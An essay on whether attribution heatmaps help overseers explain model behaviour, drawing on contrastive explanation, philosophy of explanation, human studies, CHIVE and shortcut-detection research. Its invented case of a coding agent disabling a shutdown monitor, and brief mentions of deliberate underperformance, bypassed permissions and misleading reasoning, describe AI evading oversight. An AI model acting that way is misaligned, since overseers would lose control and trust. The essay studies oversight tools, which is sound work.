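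Some researchers let the computer search for the foil. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a contrastive reason as a set of features that can change the prediction when only their values change. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the idea to simple machines that read a string of letters and accept or reject it. One machine in the paper rejects "accc" but accepts "bccc", where the first letter has changed. It also accepts "abcd", where the second and fourth letters have changed, but if only one of those two changes, it still rejects the string. A heatmap with one number per letter can't show that the second and fourth letters have to change together.

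Contrastive reasons answer a what-if question by definition, but finding the smallest one for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The comparison is also with "any other result", which is too broad for an overseer who wants to know why an agent attacked a server rather than reporting that its task was impossible.

### Contrasts between outputs

A baseline is a contrast on the input side, since it compares what the model does with two inputs. Somebody can also keep the input the same and compare two outputs, such as the scores for two categories. Suppose a classifier scores dogs by two features, fur and blue eyes, which are both 1 in a photograph of a husky and both 0 in the baseline:

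husky score = 3 × fur + 1 × blue eyes

shih-tzu score = 3 × fur − 1 × blue eyes

The heatmap for "husky" assigns 3 to the fur and 1 to the eyes, so the fur contributes most to that score. But the heatmap for "shih-tzu" also assigns 3 to the fur, and it assigns -1 to the eyes. Subtracting the second heatmap from the first leaves 0 for the fur and 2 for the eyes, so only the eyes explain why the model output "husky" rather than "shih-tzu".

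With a linear method, the contrastive map is always one category's map minus the other's. It therefore adds no information to the two separate maps, although few people could do the subtraction by eye, especially after software has rescaled the colours. If the model has only two categories and the target is a probability, the contrast adds nothing even to a single map, because the second probability is 1 − *p*. The difference is then 2*p* − 1, and its map is the ordinary map with every score doubled. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly notes that asking what would change the outcome and asking why one outcome occurred rather than another are distinct questions when there are many categories, but hard to separate when there are two.

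A complete method with both kinds of foil divides up this quantity, where A and B are the categories:

[*f*_A(*x*) − *f*_B(*x*)] − [*f*_A(*x*′) − *f*_B(*x*′)]

The user has to choose B and *x*′ separately, and a heatmap that is contrastive in one respect may still have an arbitrary foil in the other.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts heatmaps by whether the viewer's question has a foil and by how broad the category is, as in "why husky?" and "why dog?". The study tested nine methods on four image classifiers. It used five on convolutional networks and five on transformers, including iterated integrated attributions (IIA) on both, and adapted some of the methods to answer contrastive questions. For the contrast between two categories, the test blacks out more and more of the pixels that a map marks as important and tracks the gap between the two categories' probabilities.

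IIA, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four of the study's new measures. On ResNet-50, a standard network, it scored 25.1 for contrasts between two categories of ImageNet photographs, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for integrated gradients. The study attributes integrated gradients' low score to its diffuse maps, which mark many regions the categories share.

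IIA, which some of the same researchers had developed, came only third on an older contrastive measure. They take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed. They also infer from the higher scores for broad categories that "why car?" is easier to answer than "why sports car and not other cars?". I don't find this inference convincing, because the formulas for the two questions measure different things. The main results compare methods already adapted to each question, so they don't show how badly a viewer goes wrong by reading an ordinary heatmap as the answer to a contrastive question.

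### Choosing one word rather than another

The foil matters even more for language models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient-times-input scores usually highlight the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. When Yin and Neubig attributed the difference between "barking" and a foil, the map highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

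They adapted three methods in this way. The version based on deletion is the easiest to read:

score of a word = (drop in the target's score when the word is erased) − (drop in the foil's score when the word is erased)

They tested the maps on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Ordinary maps didn't always do better than random scores at identifying the deciding word. Contrastive maps generally ranked it higher than ordinary maps did, and their advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction.

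The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no heatmap, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. With deletion, they were right 63.1 per cent of the time, and 64.6 per cent with its contrastive version. Yin and Neubig report these gains as statistically significant, but GPT-2 was wrong on half of the examples, and on those the students reached only 52.3 per cent with either contrastive method, when guessing would give 50. This weakness matters for oversight because an overseer mostly needs help when a model does something unexpected.

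Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the approach on failures of small Qwen3 models in standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which a response went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They then used AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, to attribute the difference between the two tokens' scores. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" had weight against writing one in a larger model's map, but not in the smallest model's.

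For instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, the prompt heatmap alone revealed a recognisable fault in most of the cases analysed. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even after scores were traced through the model's layers. One model computed 1.0175²⁰ and wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41, an error that no word in the prompt caused. The scores did identify tokens that mattered, since masking about two of the highest-scoring ones was enough, on average, to stop the model making its error.

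But Tan and colleagues could analyse only some of the failures, because they found a clean pair of tokens in 41 per cent of the maths failures and 17 per cent of the agent failures. The agent failures are the closest to what overseers investigate, but an agent's mistake may build up over many steps, with no single token where it happened. To say that a model gave "commas" too little weight, the researchers also had to know how much weight the word deserved. That is easy when the user has banned commas, but nobody has a standard for how much weight an agent should give to a warning that it will be shut down.

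### Two motives and one heatmap

In a serious investigation, the most important contrast is between motives. In an invented case, a coding agent has orders to finish moving a database that night, and its instructions warn that a monitor will shut the session down at ten o'clock. Shortly before ten, the agent disables the monitor. The overseer computes a heatmap for the command that disabled it, and the heatmap highlights both the order to finish and the shutdown warning.

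The agent might be scheming. It wants to keep running for purposes of its own, and it acts against the monitor only when an urgent task gives it an excuse. Or it might be confused, and have concluded that the order takes priority and the monitor is just an obstacle, like a full disk. The two agents could behave identically on every version of the prompt that the attribution method tries:

| Instructions | Scheming agent disables the monitor | Confused agent disables the monitor |
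|---|---|---|
| Order and warning | 60% | 60% |
| Warning only | 10% | 10% |
| Order only | 5% | 5% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Order, warning and "shutdown takes priority over the task" | 55% | 2% |

For both agents, deletion gives the order a score of 50 percentage points and the warning 55, while Shapley values, computed from a baseline that contains neither sentence, are 25 and 30. The agents differ only in the last row. That row has an extra sentence that isn't in the original prompt, so no scoring of that prompt includes the row. Gradient methods also use points between real texts, where the two agents might differ, but an overseer couldn't tell which map belonged to the schemer.

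A scheming agent and a confused one can therefore produce the same heatmap. Both sentences are in the history of the action whichever motive is behind it, so by Lipton's condition they can't explain why the agent was scheming rather than confused. Contrasting two outputs doesn't distinguish the motives either, because both agents type the same command. The overseer can contrast disabling the monitor with an aligned completion, such as asking for more time, and learn which sentences favoured the first over the second, but the result could be the same for both agents.

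Van Fraassen's relevance relation clarifies the difficulty. He imagines being asked why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants to know what led up to it, the answer is that the milkman's clatter woke him. If the questioner wants a motive, he would have to say that he had no particular reason and got up from habit. Like the clatter, the marked sentences may well have triggered the action, but what the agent was trying to achieve is a separate question.

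A motive acquired in training also isn't in the prompt. It is present on every run, including the baseline run, so a method that scores differences between inputs can't score it. To make it part of a contrast, the overseer has to compare models, which is one of the contrasts Räz thinks researchers neglect. Anthropic did this when it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises that reward giving up on impossible tasks.

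A defender of heatmaps can rightly reply that the two motives would produce similar heatmaps on the prompt I chose but often won't on others. Suppose the instructions also included one sentence about the monitor sending its logs to the safety team and another about it taking up memory the database needs. An agent trying to escape oversight has more reason to respond to the first, while an agent that only wants to finish its task has more reason to respond to the second. If the memory sentence scored higher than the log sentence in eight out of ten task-driven agents and in three out of ten agents trying to escape oversight, seeing it do so would multiply the odds that an agent is task-driven by about 2.7. An overseer who began at even odds would then put the probability at 73 per cent.

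I think this reply is correct, and it gives heatmaps a use in model forensics. In the dispute about o3's deliberate underperformance, for example, the two sides expected the behaviour to depend on different parts of the documentation, and a heatmap might have suggested early on which passages to edit. But the overseer has to write down what she expects the map to show under each motive before she looks at it, because afterwards it is easy to invent a reason why a schemer would care about memory.

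She also has to choose the target output carefully. If the agent wrote "the monitor is in the way, so I'll stop it" just before the command, a heatmap for the command may highlight that sentence and not the instructions. She could then compute a map for the sentence itself, though a schemer might have written it too. When both motives predict the same map, the ratio is 1 and the map gives her no reason to favor either one. She needs a prompt for which their predictions differ, like the one in the last row of the table, and once she has it she can simply run the agent on it.

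## Interest-relative explanation and the people who use heatmaps

Van Fraassen tells a story about a tower to show that a shadow can sometimes explain the height of whatever casts it. A guest asks why the tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. His host says that he built it where an ancestor once greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. A housemaid says that the tower marks the spot where the host killed a woman he loved, and that he chose its height so that at every sunset its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height.

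Van Fraassen holds that the context of a question determines which facts are relevant to answering it. In another example, which he borrows from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the bend. If relevance is this flexible, a heatmap might explain a model's behaviour to anybody who finds it relevant, and the stricter standard in premise 2 would be wrong.

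The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* mention another influential pragmatic theory, Peter Achinstein's, which treats explaining as something people do by speaking, like warning or promising. Someone explains an event when she speaks intending to make it understandable by giving her listener the correct answer to a question about it. The same sentence can be an explanation when one person says it and a reproach when another does. On this view, software that draws a heatmap explains nothing, because it has no such intention. An engineer who shows the map to a hospital and says that the network relies on the tag is explaining, but the map doesn't contain that claim.

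### Useful answers and true causes

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on relevance, so that anything could explain anything else. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose a limit in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. An answer that begins with "because" must cite an actual cause, and the listener's interests determine only which cause is best to cite. On this account, Hanson's four experts are describing parts of the same causal history to different audiences. The carriage-builder is presumably talking to engineers, who can change the brake. The tower story also fits, because the host's wish for a long shadow caused the tower's height and came before both the tower and the shadow.

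Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's decisions:

goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, whose house nearby also has a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that thatch alone causes such fires, that drought alone does, that a fire needs both, or that either is enough. Replacing his roof has a pay-off of 0. Keeping it has a pay-off of 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. In fact, a fire needs both thatch and drought.

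"Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, but they don't help him equally. Suppose Bob takes statements at face value and chooses imperfectly, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to its expected pay-off. Before he hears anything, keeping the roof has an expected pay-off of −0.5, and he replaces it with probability 62 per cent. Hearing about the thatch raises this to 73 per cent. Hearing about the drought lowers it to 58 per cent, so a true statement about a cause makes him slightly more likely to keep a dangerous roof.

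The theory assumes that the speaker knows the truth and wants to help. Listeners rely on this when they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can now infer that forgetting the birthday wasn't, since Alice would have mentioned it.

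An attribution method applies the same rule whoever is looking, and a region of a heatmap may be dark only because of the baseline. People will therefore make mistakes if they read a dark region as something a helpful speaker left out because it didn't matter.

### Three readers of one map

Interest-relativity also appears in work on explainable AI. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) distinguishes four kinds of explanation by their purpose. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, and explications make an output understandable to someone. Expectation explanations support stable generalisations about what a model does, and role explanations justify using it in a particular social setting. Yao ties each kind to something people could change, and argues that none can replace the others.

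He also cites a survey of what different groups want. Users want systems they can use and trust, developers want to verify and improve them, people affected by decisions want fairness, and regulators want accountability. A single heatmap probably can't serve all of these groups.

Suppose a bank's AI agent refuses a loan, and a heatmap highlights the applicant's postcode most strongly and her income next. She wants to know what she could change. She can't easily move house, and because of the result Bilodeau and colleagues proved, the income score doesn't show whether earning a little more would help. If she wants to complain about unfair treatment, however, the highlighted postcode may give her grounds to demand an investigation.

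An engineer debugging the agent can get more out of the same map. Say she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent relies on postcodes. Checking would take a day, and finding the fault would save ten days later. The expected saving is half a day, less than the check would take, so she doesn't check. Suppose the map then shows a bright postcode, which is five times as likely when the agent relies on postcodes as when it doesn't. That raises the probability to 21 per cent and the expected saving to 2.1 days, so she runs the check and comes out 1.1 days ahead on average.

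An overseer who suspects the agent of deception needs to know whether it lied when it told auditors that it ignores postcodes. The map gives her a reason to doubt the claim, but if the postcode would be equally bright whether the agent was lying or mistaken about itself, the map doesn't help her tell which. She also wants to know what the agent does when nobody is auditing it, and this map comes from an audited run. Even if she confirmed by experiment that the agent uses postcodes, she would still have most of her investigation to do.

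### Premise 2 and partial answers

On Harding and colleagues' theory, the engineer's gain isn't enough to make the map an explanation, even for her, because usefulness is only one of the theory's two requirements. They discuss Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. After hearing about the pills, somebody who didn't know that men can't get pregnant might be less surprised that he isn't pregnant. The pills still don't explain this, because they had no effect on whether he got pregnant. Likewise, a heatmap, like a warning light, can save an engineer a day's work without identifying a cause.

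Premise 2 is therefore compatible with interest-relativity. It sets a standard only for oversight, so pluralists can accept it and still hold that the same result may explain something different to someone else.

Partial answers are harder to classify. No explanation lists every cause, so all explanations are partial. Harding and colleagues imagine two flatmates who have both been drinking Bob's milk, and either could have caused the shortage alone. An answer that names one of them is true and useful, but Bob needs both names if he wants to stop the thefts. Premise 2 allows the one-name answer, since the full answer has to include both names.

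Under premise 2, a list of possible causes counts as evidence rather than an explanation. Learning that one of five sentences triggered the agent's behavior could save an investigator hours, but the investigator still wouldn't know which one. Some pluralists would call the list a modest kind of explanation. Premise 2 still seems right, because the overseer would have to run the same experiments whatever the list was called.

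The weakness of premise 2 is that it treats help as all or nothing, when help comes in degrees. Harding and colleagues' measure suggests that we could assess how much a tool helps by giving people or auditing models a task that matters to overseers, such as predicting what a model will do, and comparing their performance with and without the tool's output.

### Feeling and predicting

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand the model's decision and whether the heatmaps made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure people's impressions of a map. Yao points out that whether an explanation is accurate and whether it produces understanding are separate questions, and that a feeling of understanding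 doesn't settle either one.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the feeling and the ability. They showed 200 people curves with random ups and downs, each with a peak or a valley added somewhere. A simulated AI labelled the peaks A and the valleys B, and a heatmap marked the part of the curve it had used. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that it only partly overlapped the true one.

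| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With the two worst kinds of map, people predicted barely better than chance, yet well over a third of them still felt they understood how the AI worked. A fourth group, whose maps had 85 per cent overlap, was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the study couldn't establish whether this differed from the result with perfect maps. People's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. An overseer can't check how correct a map is, so she can't tell whether her confidence is any guide to her accuracy.

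Even perfect maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80 per cent of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. The maps showed which parts of the curve the AI used but not what pattern it detected there, and participants had to work out the rule about peaks and valleys themselves. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the coloured regions, and not the curve underneath, when asked what pattern the AI used.

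Predicting well didn't always mean knowing the rule either. Of the 23 accurate predictors with perfect maps, 11 named the wrong pattern or none. They may have learned to use the map without understanding the AI, or may have been unable to put what they knew into words.

### Earlier tests of prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) credits the prediction test to Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 and to Hase and Bansal in 2020. In this test, people predict a model's output first without an explanation and then with one, and a good explanation makes them more accurate. In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the people with a second model, used attribution scores to guide its training, and measured whether it imitated the original better.

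The early results for heatmaps were discouraging. Baer and colleagues review three studies that compared methods on images. Colin and colleagues had people learn from heatmaps and then predict a classifier's output on new images. They found no clear link between a method's scores on technical measures of correctness and how much it helped. Nguyen and colleagues found no link between such measures and how well people and an AI classified images together. People often succeeded with poor heatmaps, presumably because they could recognise the objects anyway. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods and found that which one was best depended on whether they used people's ratings, people's performance or the technical measures. These studies used image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about how heatmaps would help somebody investigating a language-model agent. Adebayo and colleagues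 tested a different ability, whether 200 people could spot hidden faults.

Predicting ordinary outputs is also a lenient test, since a barometer can predict storms without explaining them. The test comes closer to Woodward's idea of explanation when the task is to predict what a model would do after a specific change. Investigators asked this kind of question about Mythos 5.

### Heatmaps in words and models' own reasons

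Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared attribution scores with explanations that models wrote of their own answers. They asked three small open-weight models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted a model's answer to one question from its answer to the other, with or without an explanation of the answer it was given.

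The attribution method was a version of SHAP for generated text, which scores parts of the passage by changing them and measuring the effect on the output. Hong and Roth turned the scores into statements such as "The model mainly relies on…", followed by the passage's highest-scoring sentence. The gains below are percentage-point changes in the share of predictions that were exactly correct. The last column comes from a check on one of the three models, with DeepSeek-R1 as judge.

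| What the judge received | Gain with GPT-5-mini | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 | 3.9 |
| That sentence and its top word | 8.1 to 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Highest-scoring word only | −1.1 to 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Attribution reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 | 17.9 |

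On one model, quoting the highest-scoring sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. This difference may overstate attribution's success, because the judge's instructions didn't include the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gave the judge some of the text it needed to answer the second question, as well as information about the model. This could explain why even random sentences helped, and why most of the gain vanished when another model reworded the same evidence. The highest-scoring sentence might also have helped more just because it was a more informative piece of text.

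The models' own reasoning has a similar problem. The judge gained 18.2 points on average when it used one model's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 when it predicted the answers of the model that wrote the reasoning. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

Another drawback of written reasoning for oversight is that the model may write something misleading. A reading-comprehension model has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about a Wikipedia article, but an agent that has disabled its monitor might. Attribution scores don't depend on the agent's honesty, which is a good reason to keep trying them even though written reasoning did better here.

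### CHIVE

A fairer test would let the predictor read everything the model read, and use behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system for this at Anthropic, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
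2. An investigator model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. Every experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

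The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim that some edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It then gave a probability that the claim was true. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

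- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into many directions, called latents, and here listed the most active ones with short labels

No predictor with a tool beat the one that read only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues varied how often predictors consulted a tool and how much text each consultation covered. They scored predictors on how well they ranked true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, the tools changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The main result also held for a second model under study and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

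The predictors did use the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped. In other cases, the output missed the cause or was misleading. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictors could already see both in the transcript. They needed to know how the two were connected, and the natural-language autoencoder's output included a connection for only 0.6 per cent of the claims that turned out to be true.

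None of the three tools is an attribution method. They report what a model's activity seems to represent, not how much anything contributed to an output. Attribution scores are meant to measure that contribution, so the negative result doesn't show that heatmaps would fail, but it gives no reason to expect them to succeed either. A heatmap that singled out "max" and "min" might have helped the predictor, but one that highlighted the whole function would not. Someone would also have to choose a target output, because Gemma could word the mistake in many ways.

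Karvonen and colleagues barred any tool that changes the prompt or the model's internal activity, because it could come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. This rule would exclude deletion, the obvious attribution method to try. They admit that the rule makes the test artificial, since anyone with access to the model could run the experiment.

Their defence is that a tool should be shown to work on questions whose answers people can check before anyone relies on it for questions whose answers they can't. Anthropic uses such tools on questions like whether a model believed that bypassing its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that finding it did is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, which is a what-if claim. They also note that CHIVE's cases are mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and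 that more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers planted through extra training, perhaps because a planted behaviour shows up as something the prompt doesn't account for.

One of the paper's smaller experiments is relevant to the hope that attribution can at least suggest hypotheses. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder had published four cases in which the tool revealed the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers expect that a frontier model can get roughly the right hypothesis for most strange behaviour within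 10 to 100 guesses.

If they are right, an overseer who has noticed something odd will rarely lack hypotheses, and needs help choosing between them. A heatmap that only suggests more hypotheses is then of little use to her. It could be more useful before anyone has noticed something odd and started guessing at the cause.

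## Whether heatmaps reveal faults nobody was looking for

Researchers can generate heatmaps for any input without first suspecting a fault, and heatmaps have led them to unexpected faults. But experiments with planted faults suggest that finding such faults depends heavily on which inputs the researchers have.

### The Clever Hans cases

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known surprises. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. The paper compares a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique, both trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. Heatmaps made by relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the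 older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source.

Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horses. Accuracy tests couldn't expose the problem because the test photographs had tags too. The researchers then cut the tag out of some horse photographs, which weakened the older classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

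A second surprise came from a network that played a video-game version of pinball better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. This prompted the researchers to look at the games, and they found that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Doing this on a real table would probably end the turn. Anyone watching the games closely could have seen this strategy without heatmaps.

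The neural network that had seemed to recognise horses sensibly had also learned to treat padding at the edges of a photograph as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so software padded each photograph, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. The researchers missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it with a procedure called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image in a category, shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar maps, and shows a person the groups that stand apart. Changing the style of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

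The three cases are the best evidence that heatmaps can reveal unexpected faults, because the researchers suspected none of these faults beforehand. But all three were visible in images or games the researchers already had. For the horses, they also had a second classifier whose maps showed what a sensible answer looked like. And success stories can't show how often heatmaps miss a fault, since most misses, unlike the padding, are never discovered.

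### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical researchers have usually started with a suspicion. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from hospitals with very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

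The team then trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, which it did correctly for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images. Heatmaps for this network showed that the letters marking a patient's left or right side were among the influential features. Because these maps describe the network that identified hospitals, they show which clues were available to the pneumonia network, but not which ones it used.

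DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also had good reason to suspect a fault. Developers of COVID-19 detectors had been taking their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources would predict the disease. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers computed heatmaps only after finding this drop. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the left-right letters, arrows and the edges of the image.

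To check, they swapped the letters between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps helped by turning a general worry about the data into a specific feature to test. The test at other hospitals had shown that something was wrong, but it couldn't have identified that feature.

Newer work follows much the same pattern. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) used heatmaps specifically to look for shortcuts. The heatmaps highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the study describes as a possible sign that the models relied on these features. In their 2026 study of language-model failures, Tan and colleagues started from answers they already knew were wrong. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a recent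 review, lists shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to finance, including cases where language models respond to patterns in the wording of prompts. The list shows that such faults are common, but not that heatmaps are a good way to find them.

Other researchers use heatmaps for reassurance. *FLIFuse*, which presents a network for telling viral from bacterial pneumonia, reports that the bright regions agree well with the usual signs of each disease. This agreement is good evidence only if a network relying on a shortcut would have produced a different map.

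### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Testing whether it would have requires networks with known faults and matching networks without them. Adebayo and colleagues built both in their study of hand X-rays, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signals they planted were the hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other categories made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to the signal's category, and as normal if no signal did this to more than 10 per cent.

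They tested four attribution methods and compared the maps with a standard measure of visual similarity. On their reading of it, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. Their three main measures correspond to three situations:

- The engineer knows the signal. Does a faulty network's map of an image with the signal match the signal's location?
- The engineer doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images. Do faulty and normal networks produce similar maps for them?
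- The network is normal. Does its map of an image with the signal look like a faulty network's map, or match the signal's location anyway?

These are the results for bone age:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map against the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map against the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
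| Faulty against normal network, no tag in image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty network's map against the blurred background | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The second row makes the first less useful to someone who suspects the tag, because networks that ignored the tag still produced maps that matched it moderately well. The plain gradient did worse on the dog photographs, where its maps matched the tag slightly better for networks that ignored it (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). An overseer who saw the tag highlighted in one of those maps would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

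Guided backpropagation's maps matched the tag best, but they also differed least between faulty and normal networks. This fits the method's poor results in the randomisation tests, where its maps barely changed when the weights did.

All four methods failed on the blur, with matches between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. Even a perfect map might not have helped much, because it would have been bright across the background, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the network was using the scenery. A map of locations can't show whether a network is responding to grass or to the grass being out of focus.

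Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that heatmaps would not alert an engineer who had no tagged images. Their own scale doesn't support this very well. For every method except guided backpropagation, maps from faulty and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across hands, knees and dogs, so they differed even on images without a tag. But maps can also differ between two sound networks, as they did when networks were trained on electrocardiograms, starting from different random points. An engineer can't treat a difference as a warning until she knows how much maps from normal networks differ from one another.

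The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some people saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps or another kind of explanation.

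Among people who hadn't been told about the possible signals, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The rating for a normal classifier was 4 either way. The heatmaps therefore seem to have made people somewhat warier of the faulty classifiers, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people did not conclusively reject them. Telling people about the possible signals didn't lower the rating any further. The only group to reject a faulty classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the signals and used TCAV. This method measures how much a category depends on a concept the user supplies as example images, so the user has to think of the tag first.

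### Faulty networks among normal ones

The missing comparison between normal networks is at the centre of Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal networks on the same photographs from different random starting points, and compared them with 24 networks altered in various ways. For each photograph, they computed:

anomaly score = average distance from a network's map to the normal networks' maps ÷ average distance between the normal networks' maps

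A score near 1 means the map is no more unusual than a normal network's. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs and flagged a network if its average was higher than every normal network's.

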